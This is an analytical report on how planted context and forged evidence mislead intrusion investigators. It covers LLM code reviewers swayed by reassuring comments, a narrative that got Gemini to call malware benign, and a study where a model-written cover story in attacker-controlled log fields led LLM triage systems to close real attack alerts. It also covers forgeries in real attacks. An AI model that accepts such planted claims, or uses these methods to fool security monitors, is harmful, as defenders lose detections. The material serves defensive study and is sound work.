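The scoring may hide some failures because a program counted a flaw as found whenever the model's answer contained a keyword for it. A model that wrote "there is no SQL injection here" would get credit for finding the SQL injection, a flaw that lets an attacker send commands to a database. Using the same keywords for both versions does not fully cancel this error, as Thornton argues it does, because a planted comment can introduce the keyword into the answer. The published example names the flaw while telling the reviewer not to report it. Thornton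 checked 74 answers by hand and found one case of a model only echoing a comment, among 14 answers to the more elaborate comments. This makes a large error unlikely, but 14 answers are too few to rule out a moderate one.

### What may explain the difference

Both main experiments tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the choice of model cannot explain why their results differ. After Thornton added the comments, Gemini missed four of the roughly 91 flaws it had found in the uncommented code, or about 4 percent. After Choi and colleagues added their narrative to the 35 files Gemini had recognized as malicious, it called 30 of them benign, or 86 percent.

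Chance variation probably doesn't explain much of the attack's success either. Choi and colleagues started with files that Gemini had judged correctly, so any random change in a verdict would have looked like a success for the attack. But if Gemini's verdicts varied much from run to run, some of its verdicts on the files with explicit override text would also have changed to benign, and none did.

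The results more plausibly depend on whether the model could check the claim against the material it was given. Thornton's samples were mostly 15 to 60 lines long, and the flaw was visible in the code. A comment saying that the code handles a database query safely is easy to reject when the next line shows otherwise. In the malware experiment, the model had to decide what a list of abilities was for, and nothing in the list directly contradicted the claim that they belonged to a security product. The forensic demonstration fits the same pattern, since the false note lost its effect once the model could see the photographs.

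The type of flaw may also have made Thornton's samples hard to disguise. Thornton confirmed that conventional scanning programs, which search code for known patterns, could detect all 100 flaws. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) kept the code the same and changed the information around it, such as its author's reputation or the result of an earlier scan. This affected all eight models they tested, and the models were generally 1.3 to 2 times as susceptible on flaws that require understanding what the code means as on flaws with a recognizable pattern.

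A false result from an earlier scan resembles planted evidence, and it shifted the models' verdicts by 23.5 percent on average. This figure compares a reassuring result with an alarming one, so the effect of reassurance alone may be smaller. Given the alarming context, the models flagged more harmless code along with the vulnerable code and often failed to identify the actual flaw, so they were no better at finding flaws. Shahriar and colleagues conclude that context mainly changes how readily a model raises an alarm.

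How well the claim fits the case probably matters too. In *ALIBI*, a paper unrelated to the malware study of the same name, Wu and Nita-Rotaru (2026) found that one fixed reassuring comment changed 2.6 to 17.3 percent of verdicts. Claims fitted to each case, which the visible code could not refute, changed over 90 percent. The higher figure counts a success if any of many attempts worked, so part of the gap comes from repeated attempts. Thornton's comments were fixed, and the models reviewed each version once. The narrative in the malware experiment was also fixed, so repeated attempts cannot explain its success, but it suited the abilities that many of the Windows files shared.

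Logs are more like the malware summaries than like Thornton's code, because they record that an account read a table and sent it somewhere, but seldom why. Nothing on the server contradicts the claim that a faulty backup caused the second transfer, because the intruder could have changed the settings to match. Thornton's result is therefore weak reassurance for alert triage, where the decisive facts are often missing from the records the model receives. The 86 percent figure also doesn't apply directly to triage, since it comes from one older model and 35 files.

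A direct test would use real intrusions and real faults that produced similar alerts. Researchers would add a false record, containing no instructions to the model, to some of the intrusions and compare the verdicts with those on the unmodified intrusions and the genuine faults. They would then give the model a record the intruder could not have changed and see how many wrong verdicts it corrected. Thornton's most successful defence gives some reason to expect an improvement. When the models also received the findings of a conventional scanning program, they found 96.9 percent of the flaws. That test favoured the defence because such programs could detect every flaw in the set. An intrusion investigator rarely has a second source that complete.

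## Intrusions staged as authorized tests or routine administration

Almost anything an intruder does on a network could also be explained as a penetration test or routine administration. In a penetration test, a company pays specialists to attack its systems and report the weaknesses they find. Administrators, like intruders, sign in remotely, read sensitive data and change settings. An intruder may therefore need to plant few artifacts to make investigators accept either explanation.

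### Why the logs look the same

Good testers behave like intruders, so they set off the same alerts. Red Canary, a threat detection company, leaves "confirmed testing" and other customer-approved activity out of the figures behind its threat rankings, which implies that tests sometimes trigger its detections.

Intruders also imitate administrators by using tools already on a system instead of bringing in malicious code, which NSA's *Combatting Cyber Threat Actors Perpetrating Living Off the Land Intrusions* (2024) calls living off the land. A malware scan may then find nothing, as in the 02:10 case. According to CISA's *Identifying and Mitigating Living Off the Land Techniques*, guidance from the US cybersecurity agency and its partners, common gaps in network defence make this activity hard to tell from legitimate work, even in organisations with fairly mature security.

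An alert that someone is collecting passwords on a server is far more likely during an intrusion or an authorized test than during ordinary office work. But the likelihood ratio between a test and an intrusion is close to 1, so ten more such alerts would barely change the odds between the two.

### Resemblance, authorization and scope

When investigators ask "Is this a test?", they run together three questions:

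- Resemblance: does the activity look like a test or like maintenance?
- Authorization: did someone with the right to do so approve a test or a piece of work?
- Scope: does that approval cover this activity, by this account, on this machine, at this time?

Investigators can usually tell from the logs whether activity resembles an authorized test or routine administration, but the resemblance proves little about whether it was authorized. Authorization is a decision by the company, so investigators have to check the company's records or ask the people who made the decision. To check whether the activity stayed within scope, they have to compare the approval with the logs in detail.

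In the 02:10 case, the vendor's sign-in looked like support work, and the vendor had permission to sign in to the server. But that permission did not cover sending the whole customer table to an unknown address. An investigator who stopped after confirming the permission would have missed the intrusion.

What the investigators learn from calling the vendor depends on what they ask. Before the call, the probability of an intrusion was 72 percent. The middle row repeats the earlier estimate for a call to the vendor, and the other rows give invented figures for a vaguer question and a more precise one.

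| Question to the vendor | "Yes" if the work was genuine | "Yes" if it was an intruder | Probability of an intrusion after "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you have permission to sign in to the server? | 100% | 100% | 72% |
| Was the session at 01:52 yours? | 95% | 10% | 21% |
| Did your technician copy the customer table to this address? | 95% | 1% | 3% |

The vendor would answer yes to the first question no matter who had signed in, so the answer doesn't change the odds. Someone might mistakenly answer yes to the second after seeing the company's own account name on the session. A mistaken yes to the third is much less likely, because the person answering would have to know of a technician who had copied the table.

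### A test that a phone call confirmed

Eye Security's *STORIES FROM THE SOC* (2025) describes a case in which the company's security team received alerts about suspicious commands, attempts to obtain passwords, and someone moving from machine to machine by hand. The team took these for signs of a serious attack, but it called the customer before cutting the affected machines off from the network, which could have interrupted legitimate work. The customer confirmed a scheduled penetration test of its Active Directory servers, which manage a company's accounts and passwords.

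The alerts showed only that the activity looked like an attack. On the call, the customer confirmed an authorized test of those servers, which partly answers the question of scope. Eye Security does not report whether anyone compared the testers' network addresses or accounts with those in the alerts. If an intruder had attacked the same servers that afternoon, the alerts could have looked similar, and the customer might have given the same answer.

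Under the team's rules, Eye Security's incident responders would have stepped in at once if the customer had been unreachable or unable to confirm the test. This is one favourable case from a company that sells the service, so it does not show how often such calls produce the wrong answer.

### A test that researchers reported as an attack

Even specialists may be unable to tell a test from an attack if they have no one to ask. In 2022, researchers at three security companies found malicious packages in npm, a public library of JavaScript code, that targeted German firms. One of them, JFrog, published its findings as *Npm Supply Chain Attack Targets Germany-based Companies with Dangerous Backdoor Malware*. According to The Hacker News' *Supply Chain Attack* (2022), JFrog thought the evidence pointed to either a sophisticated attacker or a "very aggressive" penetration test.

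The Record's *How a pentester's attempt to be 'as realistic as possible' alarmed cybersecurity* (2022) recounts how Code White, a German security company, came forward and explained that an intern had made the packages for simulated attacks on consenting clients. JFrog had been right to keep open both explanations, a real attack and a test, and further study of the code might never have settled the matter.

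Shachar Menashe, JFrog's director of security research, objected that nothing in the packages identified them as a test. He argued that a short label would have prevented the alarm without spoiling the test. A label would have told honest researchers whom to ask, but it would not have proved that the packages were a test, because a real attacker could write the same words. Code White replied that its clients wanted convincing threats to practise on, and that it worked closely with their defence teams. If so, the clients' teams could have identified the test, but outside researchers could not.

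### The supposed fake testers of June 2024

An Israeli case from June 2024 might seem to show attackers posing as authorized testers. CyberMaterial's *Hackers Impersonate Pen Testers for Attacks* (2024) describes it that way and credits an Israeli government investigation with the discovery. GBHackers' *Grasshopper Hackers Mimic As Penetration Testing Service To Deploy Malware* makes the same claim in its headline.

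HarfangLab's own report, *Supposed Grasshopper*, supports neither claim. HarfangLab is a French security company, as The Hacker News' *Donut and Sliver Frameworks* (2024) correctly notes. It had found a web address that imitated an Israeli ministry and delivered malware, along with related sites that imitated the brewer Carlsberg and the software company SintecMedia. Its researchers suspected that the operators might actually be testers, which is nearly the opposite of what the headlines claimed. The report never describes the operators as posing as testers.

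HarfangLab gave three reasons for this suspicion. The targets had little in common, as a testing firm's clients might. The operators relied on well-known open-source malware. One of their links led to the video for Rick Astley's "Never Gonna Give You Up", which is commonly used as a prank. None of these is strong evidence. Criminals also attack unrelated companies with free tools, and HarfangLab noted that the prank might have been a way to turn away unwanted visitors.

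HarfangLab could not connect the operation to any testing company. That is weak evidence of an attack, because Code White had not identified itself in its packages either. HarfangLab concluded with medium confidence that the activity "could be" part of legitimate tests, a cautious claim that requires only that a test be possible.

All of this evidence concerns resemblance, except the unsuccessful search for a testing company. The companies named on the sites would have been worth asking, because someone testing Carlsberg might well imitate a Carlsberg website. HarfangLab describes searching public data but does not mention contacting the companies. The case therefore remains unresolved and is not evidence that attackers pose as testers.

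### Canale's triage study

A model investigating an intrusion faces the same problem when it reads a log in which someone claims they had approval. Canale (2026) tested this in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, using a simulated company based on what Google has published about its infrastructure. The company has 200 people and 343 devices, and its 35 log sources record about 415,000 events a day. Canale added 26 types of attack and harmless work that resembles them, such as emergency repairs, nightly backups and engineers' sessions on live servers.

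Two of the attack types abuse the approval process. In one, someone uses emergency access, which bypasses the usual approval, when there is no emergency. In the other, a second person approves a sensitive request within seconds, and a change to a running program follows.

Ordinary detection software first combined signals from the logs into alerts. The software detected 39 of 73 attacks in the main triage test, which covered a day and a half. A model then received each alert with up to 25 of the events behind it and background such as a person's role, usual hours and on-call status. Its instructions stated that legitimate work often looks suspicious and that it should treat every field as untrusted data. If the model labeled an alert "benign" with a confidence of at least 0.7, the system closed the alert.

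| Triage | False alarms per day | Attack alerts closed | Detected attacks erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 32.7 | none | none |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2.7 | 31 of 59 | 17 of 39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite with a fixed policy | 7.3 | 17 of 59 | 11 of 39 |
| Gemini 4 | 3.3 | 21 of 59 | 12 of 39 |
| Gemini 4 with search tools | 9.3 | 18 of 46 | 9 of 39 |

Canale counts an attack as erased only when none of its alerts is left for an analyst. Without the policy or search tools, the two models removed about 90 percent of the false alarms but erased 31 to 44 percent of the detected attacks. The erasure rates come from 39 attacks in one simulated world. Even if the attacks were independent, the lower rate, 12 of 39, would be compatible with a true rate from about 19 to 46 percent.

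Injected instructions explain little of this loss. They appeared in a tenth of the log fields that an attacker could write to. Canale compared the same cases with and without injected instructions in every writable field of the attack's own events. The instructions made Flash-Lite close one more case but keep open three that it would otherwise have closed. They did not cause Gemini 4 to close any.

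### Cover stories in fields the attacker writes

Canale then had another model play the attacker and write cover stories. It could change only fields that a real intruder would control, such as the name of a program or the stated reason for emergency access. After each attempt it received the verdict and could try again, up to eight times against Flash-Lite and four times against Gemini 4. The budget ran out after 28 cases with Gemini 4. The table converts Canale's percentages back into counts.

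| | Flash-Lite | Gemini 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks tested | 46 | 28 |
| Closed without a cover story | 19 | 4 |
| Of the rest, closed at the first attempt | 6 of 27 | 4 of 24 |
| Of the rest, closed after all attempts | 15 of 27 | 4 of 24 |
| Of the rest, closed after all attempts with the fixed policy | 8 of 27 | 2 of 24 |

The stories that worked presented the activity as approved work, a routine check or an automated test, and did not give the model orders. Some cited a ticket, but the model had no way to look one up, so it could judge only whether the activity resembled approved work, not whether anyone had approved it.

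A real intruder would rarely see the verdict, so the first-attempt results are the better guide to an ordinary attack. Some of Gemini 4's four closures may be due to chance. About 10 percent of verdicts in the comparison of injected instructions changed for reasons unrelated to the text, and Canale found that Gemini 4 can give different answers to the same question. Most attempts also backfired, with Flash-Lite calling the case malicious after 85 percent of them and Gemini 4 after 81 percent, so an intruder who kept trying would attract attention.

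One of the ordinary detection rules in the simulation raises an alarm when someone uses emergency access but nobody has received an emergency call-out in the previous hour. The call-out record comes from a different system, so a false justification cannot satisfy the rule. But some of the successful cover stories concerned emergency access without an emergency, which is the attack this rule is meant to detect. Even a sound check like this one is of little use if a model can overrule it because of a cover story.

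Training on past cases may not help with this either. Canale trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on labelled alerts that left out ten types of attack, including emergency access without an emergency. The model closed 25 of 56 alerts about this attack after one pass through the training data, and 10 after two. When reinforcement learning (training by reward) followed the first pass, the three resulting models closed 41 to 55. Canale suspects that the reward favored closing an alert whenever the model rated an attack less than 40 percent likely, but a test of this gave mixed results.

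### What the fixed policy recovered

The fixed policy, a rule outside the model, lets the model close an alert only if the model's confidence is at least 0.9 and the detection software's risk score is below 0.9. In the first test, the policy recovered 6 of the 17 attacks that Flash-Lite had erased, but it added 4.6 false alarms a day. It limits the damage when a cover story misleads the model, but it does not check whether the story is true.

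Canale then built a complete pipeline with better detection software. It sends rare, severe signals and all high-risk alerts straight to analysts, and Gemini 4 judges only the rest, under the same policy. Across three simulated worlds of two days each, the software detected 127 of 209 attacks. The pipeline sent 102 of these straight to analysts and left the other 25 to Gemini 4, which dismissed none of them. Gemini 4 also cut false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day.

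With no losses in 25 cases, the true loss rate could still be as high as 11 percent. When Canale generated three new worlds after fixing the design, Gemini 4 erased 4 of the 128 attacks that the software had detected.

The cover-story attacker also tried seven of the 25 attacks that depended on the model, and erased none. With only seven cases, the true success rate could still be as high as 35 percent. In two of them, Gemini 4 closed the alert that carried the story, but the attack had set off another alert that the attacker could not write to. The model could therefore still be persuaded, and those two attacks were caught because each had more than one alert. An eighth attack had only one alert, which Gemini 4 left open in the original run but closed in a second run with no cover story.

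The pipeline missed far more attacks before the model read anything. In the first three worlds, it detected 113 of 128 attacks of the types that Canale had used to tune its rules, but only 14 of 81 attacks of other types.

Unlike any real company of 200 people, the simulated company also kept complete logs and suffered about 49 attacks a day. Its harmless activity did not include penetration tests, so the study is direct evidence about intrusions that pass for routine administration, but applies only by analogy to intrusions staged as authorized tests.

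### Confirming authorization out of band

Investigators can confirm authorization out of band, through a channel that the suspect account cannot write to. A ticket number in a log is not enough, because the attacker could have entered it. If investigators find the ticket in a separate system, and the suspect account could neither have created nor approved it, they have evidence that somebody else agreed to the work. Confirmation by phone provides similar evidence if investigators call a number that the company already had.

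For this to work, the company has to record each approval before the work begins. The record should name the people doing the work, the accounts and network addresses they will use, the machines they may touch, the hours, and anything they must not do. It should also name at least two people who can confirm it. Investigators can then compare the record with the alert line by line, as in this invented test:

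| | Approved test | Activity in the alert | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Monday to Friday, 09:00 to 18:00 | Wednesday, 16:40 | Yes |
| Source | Two addresses at the testing firm | One of those addresses | Yes |
| Target | Web servers | Database server | No |
| Actions | No access to customer data | Reading the customer table | No |

Activity that looks like a test may occur during an authorized test but fall outside its approved scope. Either a tester has gone too far or someone else is using the tester's access. Investigators should have the testing firm stop all work immediately. If the activity continues, the testers are probably not behind it.

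A match in time is weak evidence that the activity was the authorized test. The approved hours cover 45 of the 168 hours in the week, so an intruder who struck at a random time that week would have a 27 percent chance of falling within them. The likelihood ratio in favour of the test is therefore less than 4, and an intruder who had read the test plan could reduce it to 1 by striking only in those hours. The source address is usually stronger evidence, because an intruder would have to take over one of the testers' machines or connections to use it.

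Investigators learn more from the call if they don't describe the alert first. If they ask "What did your team do between four and five o'clock?", the tester has to name the server and the action, whereas someone who is only guessing could say yes to "Was that you on the database server?"

A language model could do this comparison if it had read-only access to the approvals and a fixed rule prevented it from closing an alert when any line was missing or did not match. Canale did not test this. A simple experiment would repeat the cover-story cases with a searchable ticket register and count how many the model still closed. It would also need to include legitimate work with incomplete tickets, because technicians forget paperwork and the rule would send all of those alerts to analysts.

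### When confirmation fails

Some companies keep tests secret from their own security teams to see how they respond. Eye Security says it regularly detects unannounced tests. If the usual contact doesn't know about a test either, they may honestly tell an investigator that none is under way. The company can avoid this by telling a few people about every test and making sure one of them is always reachable. If none of them can confirm the activity, the team should treat it as an intrusion, as Eye Security would have done. This may cut a test short, but the company will still learn that its team noticed the activity.

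Waiting for an answer also gives a real intruder more time. When a person reviewed every alert in Canale's simulation, defenders contained 32 attacks, half of them within about 29 minutes. When the model could isolate machines by itself, that time fell to about 9 minutes, but defenders contained only 17 attacks, and 2 of the model's 16 actions a day affected harmless work. While they wait, investigators can take steps that are easy to undo, such as saving the logs and blocking large transfers out of the company.

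An intruder may also control the approver. An approval from a manager's stolen account will look genuine in the ticket system, and a second approver adds nothing if the intruder controls that account too. Calling the manager can reveal a stolen account, because the manager will not remember the request, but it won't reveal that a manager is helping the intruder. For work that could expose a whole customer table, the company can require confirmation from someone outside the manager's department. An approval that arrived within seconds, or after the activity had begun, is also a reason to call.

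The hardest case is an authorized tester or vendor whose access an intruder has stolen. Menashe raised this risk about Code White's test, warning that an attacker who took over its control server could have commanded the clients' infected machines. Code White replied that nobody had compromised its systems and that it had logged every request and session. A testing firm can use such logs to list everything it did, and investigators can compare that list with the client's records. Any activity in the client's records that is missing from the list needs another explanation, even if its time, source and target all match the approval.

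The same check could fail in the 02:10 case if the intruder was working from a computer inside the vendor's network, because the vendor's records might show the session as normal. The investigators would then have to ask the technician whose name was on the session what they had been doing at 02:10.

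## Weighting evidence by what it costs to forge

An answer from the vendor's technician deserves more weight than a reassuring file name because an intruder would find the answer much harder to fake. Investigators can limit how far any single piece of evidence lowers the probability of an intrusion, based on the access, effort and risk of exposure that an attacker must accept to fake it.

### A limit on reassuring evidence

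If an intruder would fake an item with probability q, its likelihood ratio in favour of an innocent explanation can be at most 1/q, by the earlier formula for planted evidence. The table applies this limit to the second transfer, using invented values of q and the investigators' initial 80 percent probability of an intrusion. In the call-back in the last row, an investigator phones the approver on a number the company already had.

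| Evidence for the misconfigured backup | Chance that an intruder fakes it (q) | Highest likelihood ratio (1/q) | Lowest probability of an intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The process has the backup program's name | 0.9 | 1.1 | 78% |
| A record in a separate ticket system matches | 0.2 | 5 | 44% |
| The approver confirms the work in a call-back | 0.01 | 100 | 4% |

With the costs used earlier, a full investigation is worthwhile when the probability of an intrusion exceeds 4 percent. Lowering that probability from 80 percent to below 4 percent takes a likelihood ratio of more than 96. So neither the name nor the ticket can justify closing this case by itself, however well it fits the backup explanation. The call-back can justify closing it, but only barely. If approvers confirm genuine work only 95 percent of the time, the ratio is at most 0.95 / 0.01, or 95, and the case stays open.

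The limit applies only to evidence that makes the activity look innocent. An intruder has little reason to fake an approver's denial, so a denial keeps its full weight. An alarming program name also keeps its full weight, but that weight may be small, since AuditBench's models raised many false alarms over harmless tasks with alarming names. However, an attacker who wants investigators to blame somebody else does have a reason to fake incriminating evidence.

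### What determines the chance of a forgery

The probability q is the share of intruders who could fake the item multiplied by the share of those who would. If 40 percent of intruders can write to the ticket system and half of those would forge a ticket, q is 0.2. For program names, the first share is close to 1.

Whether an intruder would bother depends on effort, risk and gain. Forging pays when

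r × G > k + x × D

Here r is how much the forgery raises the chance that investigators close the case, and G is what the intruder gains if they do. k is the effort of forging, x is the chance that somebody exposes the forgery, and D is what the intruder loses if that happens. Suppose G and D are both 100, k is 5 and x is 0.1. The right side is 15, so forging a ticket is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of closure by more than 15 percentage points.

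The value of r depends on how investigators respond to tickets. If a ticket raises the chance of closure from 30 to 40 percent, the intruder has no reason to forge one. If the company starts closing every alert that has a ticket, r rises to 0.7 and forging becomes worthwhile. If the company measured q before this change, its figure would then be too low.

Checking tickets against other records has the opposite effect. If investigators exposed seven in ten forgeries, the right side would be 75 and forging would no longer be worthwhile, even if r were 0.7. Such checks deter only intruders who have something to lose. An intruder who already has the customer table and does not plan to return may not care whether anyone discovers the forgery the next morning.

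Companies cannot measure q directly because they cannot count forgeries that nobody noticed. They can ask penetration testers to try forging each kind of record, which gives some idea of how many intruders could do it, but they still have to guess how many would want to.

### Costly signals

Economists and biologists have studied a similar problem, in which one party wants to appear to have a quality that the other cannot observe. Spence analysed this problem in hiring in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). Employers cannot immediately see how able an applicant is, so they rely on imperfect indicators such as education (Spence, *Signaling, Screening, and Information*, 1981).

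Suppose a degree raises a worker's lifetime pay by $100,000. Fees and effort cost an able student $60,000 and a less able one $140,000. Only the able student gains from studying, so the degree is evidence of ability even if the course taught nothing useful. If the cost to the less able student falls to $80,000, both will get the degree, so it no longer distinguishes them. The backup settings likewise lose their value as evidence once every intruder changes them.

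The biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed a related idea in 1975 to explain displays such as the peacock's tail. His handicap principle holds that signals are reliable because they are costly to produce. Penn and Számadó (2019) reject this in *The Handicap Principle*, arguing that the costs honest signallers incur are neither necessary nor sufficient for honesty. Signals can stay honest if dishonest signallers would incur higher costs or gain less, even when honest ones incur little cost. They add that biologists misread Alan Grafen's 1990 model as support for Zahavi, when it relies on low-quality males incurring higher costs than high-quality males for the same increase in display.

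If a company's approval procedure required a ten-page justification for every night-time change, an honest technician would spend hours writing each one, but an intruder with a language model could produce one in minutes. Confirming the work by phone takes the technician a minute and is hard for an intruder to fake. Investigators should therefore judge evidence by how much harder it is for an intruder to fake than for an honest employee to produce, and not assume that laborious paperwork is trustworthy.

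Biologists use the term "index signals" for signals that are reliable because they cannot be faked. The nearest equivalents in an intrusion are traces that the activity itself has to leave. An intruder cannot send a large table out of a company without sending a large amount of data through the company's network equipment. The intruder may still be able to disguise where the data is going, or delete the record if they control the equipment.

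### Hard to change is not the same as hard to fake

Security teams already rank evidence by the trouble it causes attackers, but for a different purpose. In *The Pyramid of Pain* (2013), the security analyst David Bianco ranked the clues that defenders use to recognise an attacker by how much it hurts the attacker when defenders can block them. From bottom to top, the levels are:

- hash values, which are short fingerprints calculated from a file's contents
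- IP addresses, which identify machines on a network
- domain names
- traces that an attacker's tools leave on networks and machines
- the tools themselves
- tactics, techniques and procedures, which are the attacker's habits of working

Hashes are at the bottom of the pyramid because changing a single bit of a file changes its hash. Habits are at the top because an attacker whose habits no longer work has to learn new ones. In his talk *The Pyramid of Pain*, Bianco (2014) described retraining as probably the hardest thing an attacker can do. *Summiting the Pyramid* (Adams, Daszczyszak and Luke, 2024) extends the approach to designing detection rules that are harder to evade.

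Bianco's Pyramid of Pain ranks indicators by how hard they are for attackers to change. A cover story requires attackers to imitate someone else, which can reverse the ranking. An attacker can change a malicious file's hash in seconds but, with a modern hash function, has no practical way to give it the hash of a particular genuine backup program. Bianco called hashes by far the highest-confidence indicators. Habits are hard to give up but may be easy to copy, because security companies publish detailed descriptions of them. An investigator who used the Pyramid to decide how much to trust reassuring evidence would therefore trust a familiar way of working too much and a matching hash too little.

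### Who can write each kind of evidence

To estimate how hard a piece of evidence is to forge, investigators need to know who could have written it, what it would take to fake it, and which other record would reveal the forgery.

| Evidence | Who can write it | What forging it requires | Independent record that could expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names and command lines | Anyone who can start a program | Choosing different words | The file's hash, compared with the software maker's list |
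| Local timestamps | The machine's administrators, and whoever built the file | Changing one field | The time of the same event on another machine |
| Logs on the machine | Programs running there, and its administrators | Administrator rights and knowledge of the log's format | An earlier copy elsewhere, or network records |
| Append-only log on a separate machine | Any machine that sends to it, but only by adding lines | Sending a false line at the right time, or taking over the log server | Records from equipment that neither machine controls |
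| Digital signature | Whoever holds the secret key | Stealing the key, or inserting code before the owner signs | A second build from the same source code on a separate machine |
| Human confirmation | The person who answers | Deceiving or recruiting that person, or taking over their phone | Their work records, or a colleague in another department |

An append-only log accepts new lines but doesn't let anyone change or delete old ones. An intruder can still add false lines, but has to send each one at about the time the event supposedly happened, which means planning the cover story before knowing what the investigators will ask. An intruder who decides the next morning to blame the backup settings is too late, because the log server recorded when each line arrived.

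Investigators sometimes trust an easily forged item because it agrees with everything else. In *Stellar Performances*, the security company CrowdStrike notes that attackers can easily change the build date inside a piece of malware from the 2020 SolarWinds attack. Because the date fits the rest of the timeline, CrowdStrike speculates that the attackers left it unchanged. That is reasonable if they had no motive to change it. But a careful forger would choose a date that fits, so agreement with the timeline is weak evidence by itself.

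A company that uses a model investigator can store such a table outside the model and have the program apply the limits. *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Meng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) gives some reason not to let the model set them. GPT-5 had an F1 score of 0.68 at detecting false flags, which are clues planted to blame another group, and some models scored below 0.5. GPT-5 did well at scoring the reliability of sources, with 0.91 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5, though the two measures are not directly comparable. The paper also tests how well models weight evidence, but it scores this by how closely the wording matches a reference answer, which is a poor measure of whether the weights are right.

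### Olympic Destroyer's copied header

Olympic Destroyer, malware that attacked computer systems at the 2018 Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, contained false evidence about who had made it. Windows programs built with Microsoft's standard tools contain a short undocumented record, the Rich header, which lists the tools used and how many parts each one produced. The Russian security company Kaspersky found that Olympic Destroyer's file-erasing component had exactly the same Rich header as earlier malware from Lazarus, a group linked to North Korea.

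According to Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag*, the fingerprint completely matched known Lazarus components and matched no other file the company had seen. This shows only that a coincidence is unlikely. If one in ten of the other groups would copy the header, the likelihood ratio in favour of Lazarus cannot exceed 10, however many files the company searches.

The attackers needed only an old Lazarus file and some knowledge of the header to copy it. Making the rest of the program match would have taken more work. The header listed Visual Studio 6, an old version of Microsoft's programming tools, but the program referred to a Windows component that did not exist when that version came out. The program's start-up code came from Visual Studio 2010. When Kaspersky's researchers built an almost identical program with the 2010 tools, they got a completely different header.

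Kaspersky also found another version of the file-erasing program, with a Rich header that appeared genuine. This version's build time was 10:42 on the day of the attack, less than two hours after the attackers had struck hotels in the area. Kaspersky suggests that the attackers were in a hurry and forgot to fake the header. The build time is easy to fake, so the mismatch between the header and the code in the other version is much stronger evidence. The mismatch proves that somebody copied the header, but doesn't identify who did it.

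Kaspersky's two accounts differ on how close its researchers came to a mistake. In one, they tentatively concluded that Lazarus was responsible, then reconsidered because the motive and other details from the site did not fit. In the other, they suspected from the beginning that the match was a false flag. Other investigators were less cautious, and Check Point Research's *New Strain of Olympic Destroyer Droppers* confirms that the false flags led to wrong attributions.

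The case led the Kaspersky researcher Vitaly Kamluk to tell reporters that attribution was "getting impossible" (*Olympics hack highlights emerging false flags threat*, The Japan Times, 2018). That seems too pessimistic, since his colleagues had just exposed the forgery. But they had administrator access to an affected server and published their findings more than three weeks after they first noticed the match. A security team with hundreds of alerts a day cannot examine each one this closely.

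### SUNBURST's valid signature

A digital signature lets anyone check that the holder of a secret key signed a file and that nobody has altered it since. In 2020, attackers got SolarWinds to sign a malicious file without stealing the company's key or breaking the signature algorithm. The file was part of Orion, a SolarWinds program that companies and government agencies use to manage their networks. FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020) named the hidden code SUNBURST and dated the signature to 24 March 2020.

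The attackers inserted the code before SolarWinds signed the program. CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT* describes the software they used, which ran on the server where SolarWinds built Orion. It waited for a build to begin, replaced one source file, and restored the original when the build ended. Before replacing the file, it checked that the new version would not cause errors, and the attackers wrote their code to avoid warnings in the build log. CrowdStrike concludes that they put a lot of effort into hiding from SolarWinds' developers.

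The attackers also took their time. Microsoft's *Analyzing Solorigate, the compromised DLL file that started a sophisticated cyberattack* dates their first tests to October 2019, when they added empty pieces of code. According to Krebs on Security (2021), SolarWinds unknowingly sent customers an update containing test code that month, and the attackers had inserted the real backdoor by February 2020.

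This forgery took a lot of work, but the attackers had to make it only once to reach victims around the world. If a forgery takes 10,000 hours and gives access to 100 organisations, that is 100 hours for each. Investigators who estimate q from what their own company is worth to an intruder will therefore underestimate q when many companies rely on the same evidence.

A valid signature is strong evidence that nobody altered Orion after its release, because an attacker who did so could not have produced one. It is no evidence against tampering before SolarWinds signed the file, since the signature would then be valid every time and q is 1. An investigator who considered only tampering after release would have cleared the file.

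Orion's source code did not match the finished program, a mismatch similar to the one in the Olympic Destroyer case. The attackers restored the original source file after each build, so the source code looked clean even though the program contained a backdoor. Rebuilding Orion from the same source on a separate, clean machine would have produced a program without the backdoor. Comparing the two programs works only if untampered builds produce identical files or explainable differences, which takes some preparation.

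After breaking into their victims' networks, the attackers used disguises that took less effort, and FireEye lists records that could expose them. The attackers gave their own machines names from the victim's network. Those names also appeared in the machines' publicly visible security certificates, so a company could search internet scans for its own machine names at unfamiliar addresses. The attackers also temporarily replaced genuine files and scheduled tasks, then restored them. Anyone who inspected the machine afterwards would see the original file, but a log of file activity could still show both changes.

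### Forgeries that become cheaper

Evidence can become easier to forge over time. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) instructed agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 to imitate five well-known hacking groups, including Lazarus, and ran them against AI defenders in two simulated networks. In the ten runs where the attackers broke in, between 55 and 80 percent of the techniques they used appeared in the official profile of the group they were imitating. The researchers conclude that individuals can now imitate the methods of state-backed groups, which would undermine attribution based on those methods.

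The percentages alone do not establish this, because popular techniques appear in many groups' profiles, and an imitation of Lazarus might match another group's profile almost as well. Another limitation is that most of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which makes the agent software. Still, instructing a model to use a group's published techniques takes less skill than learning them, so the limits need regular revision. If q for the ticket rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the ticket's highest possible likelihood ratio falls from 5 to 2.

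AI models mostly reduce the effort needed to forge evidence. They may have less effect on the access required and the risk of exposure. An intruder can use a model to write a convincing ticket but still needs an account that can file it. A model can also imitate an approver's voice, but that does not help when the investigator calls the approver, unless the intruder also controls the approver's phone.

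### Attackers who can afford the forgery

Capable attackers may forge evidence even when it takes a lot of money or effort, and a single average value of q doesn't show this. Suppose one intruder in 100 would arrange a false answer to the call-back and the other 99 never would. The average q is then 0.01 and the highest ratio is 100. At a company that attracts mainly state-backed attackers, one intruder in two might arrange a false answer, and the highest ratio for the same call-back would be 2. Investigators therefore need to estimate q for the intruders their company is likely to face.

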